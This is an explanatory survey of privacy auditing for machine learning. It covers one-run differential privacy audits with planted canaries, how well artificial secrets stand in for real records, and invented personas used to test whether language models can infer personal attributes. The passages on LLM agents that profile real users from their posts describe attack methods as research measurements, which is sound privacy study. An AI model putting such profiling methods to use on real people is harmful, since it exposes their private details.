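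These results came from a "white-box" audit, in which the auditor sees every update during training. The team used artificial gradients as canaries, each affecting a single parameter, rather than pictures. In a "black-box" audit, the auditor can only add ordinary training examples and inspect the finished model, and the bounds are far lower. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* that the standard attack gave a bound of 0.16 for a network trained on 47,500 pictures.

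They then improved the attack to account for pictures that are easy to classify even if the network was not trained on them. They trained a second network to predict how well the audited network would do on each picture if that picture had not been in its training data. A canary now counted as suspicious only if the audited network did better on it than predicted. The bound rose to 0.21, and in some smaller experiments it roughly tripled. The training method had not changed, so a low bound may mean only that the attack was weak.

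### Tighter bounds and what they assume

Even with good attacks, one-run bounds fall well below the true ε. In a simple example from Steinke and colleagues, the true value is 4.38. They give each of 100,000 canaries a noisy score, and their best bound is 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Part of the gap comes from δ, because the analysis has to allow for contrived algorithms that concentrate their small probability of failure into failing on many canaries at once.

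Later methods do better by using what auditors know about the noise. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and a version of the guarantee called Gaussian differential privacy describes what such noise protects. It has one parameter, μ. A method satisfies it if telling M(D) from M(D′) is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves coincide at μ = 0 and move apart as μ grows. The best possible attack then has

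TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack detects 26% of canaries if μ = 1 and 64% if μ = 2.

An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5% implies that μ is at least Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.05), or about 1.90. With δ at one in 100,000, that corresponds to an ε of about 9.4, compared with only 2.48 from the general formula. Neither figure allows for sampling error. The Gaussian figure is higher because it relies on an assumption that the general formula doesn't make. Under that assumption, the attacker could choose a much stricter threshold that raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 times and still detect the canary 0.9% of the time, which is 900 times the false alarm rate.

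Boglioni and colleagues describe a method in which Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri use the whole curve of possible error rates. The auditor pairs the canaries, plants one from each pair and guesses which one was planted. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* by accounting for auditors submitting only their most confident guesses. They report bounds that match the true privacy level for several standard methods, including Gaussian noise.

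Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) drop the guesses altogether in *Let's Ask Gauss*. They add up each canary's signal over the whole of training, fit one bell curve to the scores of the planted canaries and another to those of the controls, and calculate ε from the two curves. To see whether tighter bounds matter in practice, they put three deliberate bugs into DP-SGD code that claimed an ε of 8:

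| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled at twice the stated rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit catches a bug only if its bound exceeds the claimed 8. The 2023 method catches none of the three bugs, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method catches two, and the newest method catches all three. However, the newest method needs white-box access, and its bound is valid only if the scores follow bell curves. These three bugs change the curves' position or width but not their shape. A bug that produced the wrong kind of noise could make the bound unreliable, so an auditor who suspects one should use a method with fewer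 assumptions.

### Interference between canaries

One-run audits also lose power because the canaries interfere with each other. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) examine what such an audit can find with the best possible guesses. They illustrate its limits with three toy algorithms whose ε is infinite, meaning they guarantee no privacy.

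One algorithm picks a record at random and publishes it. An auditor who plants 1,000 canaries and runs the algorithm once learns about one canary and has to guess at random about the other 999. One correct guess is not enough to show a leak. Another algorithm usually outputs nothing but occasionally publishes the entire dataset, so an auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing wrong.

The last outputs only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. An attacker who knows whether every canary but one was included can then work out the remaining one with certainty, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against that attacker. The one-run auditor doesn't know how any of the coins landed, so it learns nothing from the output. This is an extreme case of the interference described earlier. Keinan and colleagues adapted the term "interference" from *Privacy Audit as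 Bits Transmission* (2025).

DP-SGD mixes its inputs in a similar way, because it adds the gradients together. Giving each artificial gradient its own parameter avoids this mixing but limits how many canaries fit. Keinan and colleagues found that putting several canaries on each parameter can improve the audit. With a true ε of 2, one canary per parameter gave an average bound of 0.49 and eight gave 0.62, but beyond a certain point adding more made the audit worse. They also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so that the auditor can subtract the effect of canaries already revealed. In a simplified, single-step version of DP-SGD, this stopped crowding from weakening the audit.

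Real pictures and sentences affect many parameters at once, so in a black-box audit the canaries have to be dissimilar. Dagréou and colleagues, whose optimised pictures the previous section described, measured interference by how much a canary's effect on its own score depends on which other canaries are present. Penalising similarity between canaries cut interference by about a factor of ten and raised detection from 11% to the 31% already mentioned. That 31% is an average over 15 runs, and detection in the worst run was only 17%. An auditor who trains only once can't know whether detection in that run was unusually low or high. Although these canaries were much easier to detect than those of Boglioni and colleagues, they did only about as well when used to put a bound on ε.

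Xiang and colleagues' claim of tight audits is compatible with Keinan and colleagues' claim that one-run audits have fundamental limits, because those limits apply to audits that use only the share of correct guesses and assume nothing about the noise. An auditor who knows the noise can draw stronger conclusions from the same guesses, but still can't recover a signal that other canaries have obscured.

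### Do unrealistic canaries count?

Backpropagation Clipping makes a privacy claim about every possible record, so a single exception is enough to refute it. An artificial record is better than a real one for finding an exception, because the auditor can make it as strange as necessary to approach the worst case. The canary used here, a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard in the corner, looks nothing like a medical record. That would be a serious problem if the aim were to estimate how often patients' records leak.

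An audit can disprove a differential privacy guarantee only if it stays within the guarantee's terms. The auditor must change only one record, or one user's records if the guarantee covers users, and the attack must use only what the guarantee allows an attacker to see. The standard proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every intermediate update, so a white-box attack can refute a claim based on that proof. If a developer claims a smaller ε for the finished model alone, an attack that uses the intermediate updates does not disprove that claim.

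The statistics also have to be sound. At 95% confidence, up to one in 20 audits of systems that keep their privacy promise could wrongly find a violation. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that their real confidence is lower than 95% because they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by trying 25 pictures to find a good canary, choosing the threshold in another trial, and then discarding all those models and training new ones for the final test.

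A successful audit doesn't measure how much ordinary records leak. The bug in Backpropagation Clipping weakened the noise for every record, so there was reason to worry about real data too. But the 2.79 figure applies to one picture, which the team chose because it was easy to detect.

An audit that finds no violation is even less informative. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their canary had gone undetected, this would not have confirmed that the system was private, because the guarantee also covers all the records they didn't try. In the audits of deliberately broken code, the 2023 method reported a lower bound of 5.5 when the true ε was 22, so it missed the violation of the claimed 8. Keinan and colleagues warn that developers could use such results as a "fig leaf" for poor guarantees. A canary may also fail to reappear because the model had fewer training updates, not because the noise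 protected it. The study of small models for computer security teams tests this possibility separately.

Even a correct guarantee doesn't prevent every leak. Suppose 200 emails in a company's archive mention that a director is seriously ill. Removing any one of them hardly changes what a model learns, so the model can reveal the illness without violating a guarantee that covers single emails. For all 200 together, the guarantee allows an outcome to become up to e^(200ε) times as likely, which is about 485 million times even when ε is 0.1.

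The guarantee also doesn't protect people who aren't in the data, such as the stranger whose home town a model infers from a complaint about a ferry. Differential privacy compares training with and without a person's record, and the stranger has no record to remove. Canary audits can't detect either problem, because a canary is a secret that appears nowhere else, and any owner it had would be in the training data.

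## Whether planted secrets leak as real records do

A canary can disprove a privacy guarantee even if it looks nothing like a real record. But a developer who wants to know how many patients or customers a model puts at risk needs canaries that leak about as often as those people's records. To check this, a tester has to plant real and artificial records in equal numbers, attack both the same way and keep controls for each.

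### Real emails against artificial ones

Mitchell and colleagues ran such a comparison at Google, using the Enron emails. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, by training it further on the emails. They repeated this for each kind of planted text, each time planting 3,000 items and keeping another 3,000 as controls. One kind was real Enron emails held back from the training data. The artificial kinds included random word fragments, templates such as the one about Kim Wells, and emails that Gemma itself wrote about office life at an energy company.

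The team made some of Gemma's emails stranger by raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. At 0.8, one email warns that track maintenance will delay a propane delivery. At 2.0, the emails start normally and turn into nonsense, and at 3.0 they are nonsense almost from the start.

In one test, each planted item appeared ten times in the training data, and the attacker saw only the 100,000 emails that the fine-tuned model generated. The team trained a second copy of Gemma on these emails and checked whether this raised the probability it assigned to the planted items, relative to the controls. If it did, the generated emails had retained some trace of those items.

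| Planted text | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 12% | 32% |
| Random word fragments | 2% | 17% |
| Real opening, model-written ending | 17% | 39% |
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 17% | 40% |
| Model-written, temperature 2.0 | 33% | 65% |
| Model-written, temperature 3.0 | 24% | 53% |

An auditor who planted the emails written at temperature 2.0 would have reported a detection rate 2.7 times that of real emails, while random fragments would have given a fifth of the rate for real emails. The ordinary-looking artificial emails came closest, but still gave a rate about 40% too high.

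The differences also depend on the attack. Using a simpler attack based on word-pair counts, which Meeus and colleagues had used, the team detected between 1.2% and 1.8% of each kind of planted text at a false positive rate of 1%. An auditor with only that attack would have concluded that real and artificial emails leak equally little.

The team also attacked the fine-tuned model directly. In a reconstruction test, they gave it the first 50 word fragments of each planted item, asked for the next ten, and subtracted the number of successes on the controls. Emails written at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 scored higher than every other kind, including real emails, however many mistakes the team allowed in the answer. Stranger emails worked best for detection. A model can show signs of having been trained on an improbable string that it would never write, so the best canary for one test may be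 a poor choice for the other.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that Gemma's own emails leak more because its own style is easy for it to learn, while the high temperature makes each email distinctive. Another possible reason is that the Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so Gemma may already have been trained on many of them, leaving less for the fine-tuning to add. If so, a company's unpublished emails could leak more than the Enron emails did.

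How well a model memorises planted text also depends on the training method. The team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. In experiments with a smaller Gemma model, the smallest add-ons memorised ordinary-looking text best, and larger ones could memorise more unusual text. When the team trained the whole model instead, even the random fragments became perfectly detectable. A random string may therefore understate or overstate the leakage of real emails, depending on the training method.

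All these items appeared ten times, but most real emails appear once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares canaries that appeared only once when a language model was trained from scratch. A canary built around a rare token left a measurable trace, and a "Gaussian watermark", a pattern of added random noise, left a stronger one. A standard membership inference attack on ordinary text found nothing. The difference may come partly from the attacks rather than the text, but specially designed canaries that appear only once can show leakage where a standard test on ordinary records shows none.

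### The same canary under different conditions

Even the same canary can give very different results. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models to turn rough emails into formal ones. Each canary's formal version ended with the sender's name and a four-digit code. The rough version left out the code, so the model could produce the code only by memorising it.

In one set of runs, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 64 canaries (planted secrets) that each appeared twice among 66,176 training examples. The canaries' exposure was about what it would have been if the model had never seen them. In other runs, the researchers used a mix of canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. In these runs, the canaries that appeared twice had exposure well above the level expected for unseen ones, and the model could recite many of those that appeared four times.

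Canaries that appeared twice left a trace only when more frequent canaries were also present, as in the mixed runs. A developer who wants to find out how many repetitions are dangerous would naturally plant canaries at several frequencies too, and would conclude that two appearances are enough.

The runs also differed in their number of canary examples. Under the team's design, a mixed run contains roughly 1,300, about ten times as many as a run in which all 64 canaries appear twice. The mixed results are also less precise, because they rest on 32 measurements for each frequency, from three trained models. But the effect recurred when the team trained larger models on more useful tasks. When the team trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify bank customers' questions, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits by themselves and 13.29 bits, the maximum,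 alongside more frequent ones.

Nobody has established the cause. Perhaps the frequent canaries teach the model that a sender's name predicts a code, which makes other pairs of names and codes easier to learn. Two further experiments bear on this idea:

- The team trained Qwen3-4B on 64 canaries and 64 companions, all of which appeared eight times. When the companions' last appearances came shortly before those of the canaries instead of shortly after, exposure rose for 86% of the canaries, and the median change was 4.77 bits. The total number of examples stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference.
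- They then replaced the companions with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure was 1.16 bits, compared with 7.21 with the repeated companions and 1.91 with no companions. Seeing the format 512 times was therefore not enough to produce the effect, although this comparison used only one training run per condition.

It is hard to say which test is closer to real data. Canaries planted at mixed frequencies resemble a bank's emails, which may contain thousands of names with reference numbers, some repeated dozens of times. They are less like a single password that someone pasted into an email, with no similar secrets around it.

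The timing of a canary's appearances changed the result as well. With GPT-OSS-20B, the team put all eight appearances of each canary into the first, middle or last fifth of training:

| Size of training updates | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 bits | 8.74 bits | 13.29 bits |
| Shrinking towards the end | 8.76 bits | 8.16 bits | 1.32 bits |

The model remembered recent canaries best when the updates stayed the same size. When the updates shrank, as they do in many real training runs, the last canaries hardly changed the model. A tester can avoid part of this problem by spreading canaries through the data the same way the real records are spread.

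Whether the model could see the secret in its input had the largest effect. If the rough email contained the code, the model learned to copy it. After 64 appearances of each canary, every Qwen3 model trained with the code hidden could recite all 64 codes. The models trained with the code visible could recite none once the team removed it from the input. GPT-OSS-20B gave a similar result, with a median exposure below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances with the code visible.

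In real training data, a customer may type an order number that the company's reply repeats, so a model trained on such replies can learn to copy it from the message. A clinic's reply may instead contain a diagnosis that the patient's message did not mention, which the model can produce only from memory. A canary with a hidden code would overstate the risk to the order number, and one with a visible code would understate the risk to the diagnosis. These errors apply to fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict only the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of training and caution that abstract facts about a person may not behave like codes.

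The kind of secret planted can also affect which protection looks best. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted made-up drug names, such as "Mabsartinib", in artificial medical records. They then ran a filter that removes people's names, addresses and phone numbers. It left the drug names in place, so the filtered records leaked about as much as the originals. If the planted secrets had been phone numbers, the same filter might have looked nearly perfect. A hospital worried about both identities and diagnoses would need to plant secrets of both kinds.

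The team planted a different group of 20 canaries at each frequency, and also found that some groups were harder to predict than others before any training. The group that appeared 32 times happened to be a hard one. Without scores from the untrained model, the team could have underestimated how much the model had memorised those drug names.

### Realistic and reserved identifiers

*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, the study of small models for computer security teams, offers some evidence on whether reserved identifiers leak as much as realistic ones. It compares network addresses reserved for documentation with more realistic identifiers, including private network addresses and Brazilian-style computer names. Each identifier appeared ten times in artificial vulnerability records modelled on a Brazilian security team's data.

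| Model | Exposure of reserved identifiers | Exposure of realistic identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.09 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.85 bits | 4.88 bits |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.32 bits | 3.88 bits |

In a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, the two groups scored about the same.

The study's explanation is that documentation addresses such as 203.0.113.42 appear in many manuals, so a model already assigns them and their neighbours about equal probabilities. A computer name such as prod-srv-042.interno.rnp.br combines rarer pieces, which makes it more distinctive and gives the model more to memorise. If this is right, the safest canaries may understate how much real identifiers leak.

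The evidence is weak, however. With only 20 canaries, two or three unusually easy ones could produce a gap of this size. The groups also seem to differ in more than realism. The study describes computer names as part of the realistic group, and they were among the most exposed identifiers overall. A better test would compare reserved addresses with ordinary ones, and made-up computer names with genuine ones.

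The same study shows how a canary test can give a protection credit for something else. Differentially private training reduced exposure, but it also used about 300 training updates instead of 2,400, because it processed the records in larger batches. The study therefore includes a version with the larger batches and no added noise:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
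|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.98 | 4.48 | 3.60 | 3.49 |
| Larger batches, no noise | 3.20 | 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 2.68 | 2.60 | 1.26 | 1.54 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 2.92 | 2.51 | 1.45 | 1.50 |

Most of the fall in exposure, measured in bits, occurred before the researchers added noise, and adding it made no statistically significant difference. The version without noise also compressed the model to save memory, so the researchers also tested stopping ordinary training after about 300 updates. This reproduced between 66% and 132% of the reduction, depending on the model, and 100% on average.

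That last check may not isolate the effect of the number of updates. If the batches stayed at four records, as the description implies, each canary appeared about four times in the shortened run instead of 30, which alone would reduce memorisation. The comparison with larger batches doesn't have this problem, and it still shows that the noise added little.

The two kinds of training are not equally safe even when their canary scores are equal, because only differential privacy comes with a limit on leakage that also covers records more exposed than these 20 canaries.

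### Counting real details in generated text

Canaries can also make a protection look more effective than it is. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024), Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues looked for both canaries and details from genuine records. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, on hospital notes and on case notes from a county's child protection service. The model then wrote about 30,000 new notes of each kind.

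The team invented a name, an address, a number and an email address for each dataset and ranked each of them among 10,000 alternatives. In the hospital notes, the canaries ranked as follows, with 1 meaning that the model found the canary more probable than any alternative:

| Canary | Ordinary training, no copies | Ordinary training, 100 copies | Private training (ε = 8), 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
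| Name | 6,086 | 4,628 | 3,356 |
| Address | 4,565 | 5 | 3,967 |
| Phone number | 1,217 | 1 | 818 |
| Email address | 1,003 | 1 | 1,410 |

Ordinary training moved three of the four canaries to the top of the ranking or close to it. With private training, increasing the number of copies of each canary from one to 100 moved none of them by more than 114 places. On this evidence, private training almost eliminated memorisation.

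The team then searched the generated notes for identifying details from the real ones, together with up to four neighbouring words. After ordinary training, they found 16,271 distinct phrases from the hospital notes. They still found 10,312 after private training at ε = 8, and 8,934 at a stricter setting. For the child protection notes, private training at ε = 8 cut the number by 61% or 69%, depending on which of the paper's two sets of counts is used. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that canary tests may fail to show how much a model leaks.

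Real details might leak even when canaries don't. A child's name may appear in many case notes, in different sentences, and other people may share parts of it. A privacy guarantee that covers single notes does not cover the family's whole file, and a canary that repeats one sentence is a poor imitation of that file.

But the counts lack controls. A model could write a common first name next to the word "visited" without having memorised anything. The hospital notes were already anonymised, so their details were markers such as "Hospital1 18", whose parts recur throughout the data. If the team had kept some notes out of training and also searched for their details, the difference between the two counts would have shown how many phrases came from memorisation.

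The canary results are also uncertain. The email address ranked 1,003rd out of 10,000 without being planted, an exposure of 3.3 bits. The name stayed near the middle of its ranking even after 100 copies were planted. With only four canaries per dataset, the results depend heavily on which secrets and alternatives the tester chooses.

*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) later included both kinds of test in a free toolkit. The toolkit also lets experts view generated notes beside similar real ones, because a count doesn't distinguish harmless details from serious leaks. For example, repeating a judge's name from a court case may be fine, but repeating a patient's name from a medical note is not.

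*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorisation using cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses that already occur in training data. A hash is a string of apparently random characters in a fixed format, so a tester can generate any number of new ones that were just as likely to have occurred in the data. If the model consistently rates the hashes from its training data as more likely than the new ones, it has memorised them. Because nothing has to be planted, the test works on finished models, provided that the tester knows some strings that were in the training data. However, it measures how well the model memorises random strings, which may differ from how well it memorises a medical history.

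*Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models for studying memorisation. Its training data includes invented biographies, with random birthdates and email addresses, and the opening sentences of European court records, which describe the people who brought the cases. Researchers can compare what the same model leaks about invented and real people, but they have to allow for differences in style and length between the biographies and the court records.

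### The average record and the most exposed one

When real and artificial records leak at different rates, which rate matters depends on the question being asked. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that tests should measure the most vulnerable records, because an average can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. Their example is a "name and shame" system that publishes one person's record in full and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 1,000 people in the data, the average leakage is only 0.1%, even though one person's entire record is public.

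In tests on image classifiers, focusing on the most vulnerable records raised the measured leakage by a factor of between two and more than 50. It also changed the ranking of the protections being compared, so a developer who relied on averages could have chosen the wrong one.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues at Google planted one copy of each item and trained a small Gemma model with very weak differential privacy. They set a warning level at the point where an attacker could detect 75% of planted items while wrongly flagging 25% of controls. The model-written emails crossed it, but real emails and the older canary designs did not, so an auditor who planted only real emails would have passed the model.

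The team takes this as proof that the stronger canaries are needed to reveal an unsafe setting. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect every possible email, including very unusual ones. But the same experiment suggests that typical Enron emails were not at the same risk.

A canary test can overstate and understate leakage at the same time. Suppose a model has trained on 10,000 medical records, and an attacker can detect 10% of the ordinary ones but 95% of the 20 that describe very rare conditions. The average detection rate is 10.2%. If an auditor's canaries leak at 30%, the test overstates typical leakage about threefold and understates the risk to those 20 patients by about the same factor.

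A test is likely to overstate the risk of leaks when testers choose canaries because models memorise them easily, or repeat them more often than real records. It is more likely to understate the risk when its canaries are too familiar, too random for the model to learn, or of a kind that a filter removes while missing other secrets. It is also likely to understate the risk for people whose details recur in many forms, since most canaries are exact copies of one sentence.

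To estimate how many people a leak would affect, a developer should plant ordinary-looking records about as often as real ones occur, and treat the result as rough. Showing that nobody in the data is at significant risk, as the European Data Protection Board expects for a model described as anonymous, requires planting the most easily memorised records available.

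## Invented people in text, compared with real users

For a canary test, researchers have to invent only one secret. To test attribute inference, they need an invented author whose age, job and home town they know but the text only hints at. To test whether an assistant can keep a confidence, they also have to invent friends, colleagues and a mailbox.

### Building a coherent person

The quickest way to invent someone is to draw every detail separately from a library such as Faker. Each detail looks plausible, but the result may be a 19-year-old with a doctorate, married to someone who is recorded as single. Such contradictions do little harm in a memorisation test, as the example of Kim Wells showed.

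Invented people whose details are drawn separately at random are unsuitable for testing record linkage, in which a system decides whether two records describe the same person. The hard cases are a father and son with the same surname and address, or a woman who has moved house and changed her name since the older record. Random draws hardly ever produce either case, because the invented people have no relatives and no past. Tests of an assistant's memory have the same problem. To check whether the assistant uses someone's current employer and not the previous one, the tester needs a person who changed jobs on a known date.

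Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, build people in a different order:

1. The program picks a type of household. In the American version, 28.5% of households are people living alone, 26.5% are married couples without children and 19% are married couples living with adult children. The dataset contains no minors.
2. The household type determines which people are needed and limits what they can be like. Spouses' ages have to be fairly close, adult children are normally between 18 and 28, and siblings are at least three years apart where possible.
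3. The program fills in each person's details, starting with age. Nobody under 25 can have a doctorate. Age and education affect the choice of job, and the job sets the salary range.
4. It links the relatives, so that each spouse's record points to the other's.
5. It writes the person's history last, working backwards from the present, so that the latest move leads to the current address and the latest job change to the current job.

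The published population has 100,000 adults in 40,338 households, with 709,228 dated events. Every link between relatives leads to an existing record, and no event happens before the person's birth. In the five countries that Selvam and Ghosh checked fully, all 90,000 people satisfy the program's consistency rules. Satisfying the rules doesn't make them realistic, and the paper reports that the population missed its target for matching official statistics on age, education and marital status, most clearly in India.

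Selvam and Ghosh also looked for accidental matches with real people. They compared names, birth years and birth cities with those of 683,897 people in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and found 342 possible matches. At the screening method's target error rate, only about 20 of these would be false alarms. They also found with a prototype that realistic email addresses at public providers can match real accounts in lists of hacked ones, so the published version uses a reserved domain that cannot receive mail.

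The screen covers only notable people, so some of the 100,000 invented people almost certainly share a name and birth year with a private individual. Selvam and Ghosh point out that a register for checking this would itself endanger privacy.

A small linkage test used the population. A model saw a customer's record and a possible match, and had to answer "match", "no match" or "refer to a human". With complete records, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6 were all right at least 95% of the time. When the records did not contain enough evidence to decide, Kimi K2.6 declared a match in 38% of cases, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4 and 0.6% for Grok 4.3. However, GPT-5.4 was often too cautious, and referred 80% of 40 decidable cases to a human.

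A tester could hardly have built these cases from unconnected fields. But Selvam and Ghosh did not run the test on invented people built in any other way, so they have not shown that starting with the household is better than other ways of making those people coherent. They also have not yet completed a privacy test with the dataset.

### An invented Reddit

Yukhymenko and colleagues' invented Reddit users make up a dataset called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with the eight attributes to be inferred, and then described how a person with that profile would probably write. For each of 103 discussion threads, a program generated an opening question on a subject that tends to draw out personal details. A language model then replied as the invented people who would find the subject interesting, with instructions to reflect their profiles strongly but never state the attributes outright.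 This produced 7,823 comments.

GPT-4 tagged the comments that revealed personal information, and a human reviewed them all, rejecting 676 of GPT-4's 4,748 tags and adding 658 that it had missed. The team then combined each person's tags and kept only those that agreed with that person's profile. That left 1,110 facts, each graded from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to infer.

To see whether the comments looked real, the team showed 40 people a mixture of 500 invented comments and 500 genuine ones from Reddit. The readers judged 79% of the invented comments and 83% of the genuine ones to be real, so they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

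But they saw only single comments, and whole threads would probably be easier to spot. In one published thread about sexism at work, at least six comments say that one field or another isn't immune to it. Almost everyone in the thread also mentions their line of work, which real people do less often.

### The same test on real and invented users

Yukhymenko and colleagues set out to repeat *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on real Reddit users. They used the same prompts and scoring, giving the model all of one person's comments at once and asking it to reason step by step towards each attribute.

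GPT-4 did best in both studies, with 76% accuracy on the invented users. Over 18 models, accuracy was about 10% lower than on real users. The drop was similar from model to model, so their order stayed the same, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, as they had on real users. The team also compared GPT-4's accuracy on each attribute with the earlier study:

| Attribute | GPT-4's accuracy on invented users | Difference from real users (points) |
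|---|---|---|
| Education | 73.0% | +5.2 |
| Occupation | 73.9% | +2.3 |
| Location | 80.0% | −0.2 |
| Income level | 66.7% | −4.2 |
| Birthplace | 88.0% | −4.7 |
| Sex | 92.8% | −5.0 |
| Age | 69.4% | −8.9 |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | −12.3 |

These differences average −3.5 points, less than the overall drop of about 10%, possibly because overall accuracy gives more weight to attributes that come up often. Occupation, one of the harder attributes for GPT-4, accounts for 232 of the 1,110 facts in SynthPAI. If the real users' comments revealed a different mix of attributes, some of the drop would come from the mix rather than the writing.

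Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. SynthPAI has only 36 facts about birthplace, so chance could move that score by ten points either way. It has 129 facts about relationship status, where the margin is about seven points, so the 12-point gap there is probably real.

Both studies also tested whether a commercial anonymiser, which removes details such as place names from comments, prevents inference. On the invented users, GPT-4 still got about half the locations right from the clues that remained. The study of real users' comments had also found that such tools often fail to prevent inference. For a developer choosing how to protect users, this agreement is more useful than agreement about which model guesses best.

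### How much the agreement proves

The matching order of the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy on this task closely follows a model's general ability. A mathematics exam might well have ranked them in much the same order. The real-user study also has no scores for some of the 18 models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, because it appeared before they did.

A later study allows a partial check with other real people. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a group of LLM agents that collect someone's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. They ran it with six models on SynthPAI and on the tweets of 220 real public figures, academic researchers and PhD students, after masking names and places. Averaging their published scores over SynthPAI's eight attributes and over the three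 groups of Twitter users gives:

| Model | Invented Reddit users | Real Twitter users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3 | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 80.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 2 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 | 77.6% | 83.0% |

Only Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 change places. This supports rank agreement, although again mostly between models of clearly different ability. The scores can't be compared across the two columns because they measure different things. The SynthPAI score is the share of known facts that the system got right, while the Twitter score is the share of the system's own claims that were correct, as judged by GPT-4 for public figures.

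Level agreement is doubtful for other reasons. Yukhymenko and colleagues left out obvious self-disclosures, such as a post giving the writer's age, location and income, because inferring those is trivial. They consider this a main reason why the invented users were slightly harder. The difficulty grades partly support this explanation. None of the facts about age has the easiest grade, and GPT-4 did much worse on invented users' ages than on real users' ages. More than half the facts about occupation have the easiest grade, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that attribute for invented users than for real ones. But 39% of the facts about relationship status also have the easiest grade, and that attribute has the largest gap between invented and real users.

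Leaving out the obvious cases is sensible when comparing how well models reason, but not when estimating how many people a system could profile, because it removes the people who are easiest to profile.

Other choices made the task easier. The threads were on revealing subjects, and the people in them wrote to reflect their profiles. Real users bury such clues in much more text:

| Dataset | Average posts or comments per user | Average words in each |
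|---|---|---|
| Real Reddit users | 857 | 42 |
| Real Twitter users | 123 | 21 |
| SynthPAI | 26 | 19 |

Multiplying the averages gives about 500 words for an invented user and 36,000 for a real Reddit user. Du and colleagues chose very active Redditors, so the typical gap is smaller, but even their Twitter users wrote about five times as much as the invented people. More text gives an attacker more clues but also more irrelevant material to sort through. The scores on real and invented users may therefore be fairly close partly because errors cancel out, and they might not cancel out for another platform or method of attack.

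The 76% figure covers only the 1,110 facts that the team judged possible to infer, out of 2,400 in the 300 profiles. If GPT-4 got 76% of those 1,110 right, it recovered about 35% of all the facts, not counting lucky guesses about the rest.

Accuracy on the same invented people varies between studies. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025), a study of a defence against profiling, reports that eight models were between 68% and 84% accurate on SynthPAI when no defence was used. Llama 3 70B scored highest. In the original SynthPAI study, no model scored above 76%. Differences in prompting or scoring can therefore matter about as much as the difference between real and invented users.

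### GPT-4 as author and test subject

GPT-4 wrote the profiles and the descriptions of each person's style, proposed most of the labels, and was then one of the models tested. This could have given it an advantage over other companies' models, but the scores show no clear sign of one. GPT-4 was the most accurate model on invented people, but it was also the most accurate on real users. If familiar material had helped it, its accuracy should have fallen less than the other models' did from real users to invented people, but it did not. On relationship status, Claude 3 scored 86.5% and GPT-4 scored 79.2%.

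A problem that affects every model is harder to detect. GPT-4 chose a writing style to suit each invented person's age, sex and job. If it writes a 60-year-old's text in a stereotyped way, other models that learned the same stereotype from similar training data can use it to guess the age. Real 60-year-olds fit the stereotype less reliably. In the comparison by attribute, GPT-4 guessed ages less accurately for invented people than for real ones, which is some evidence against this problem, but a stereotype could still make up for clues missing from the invented text.

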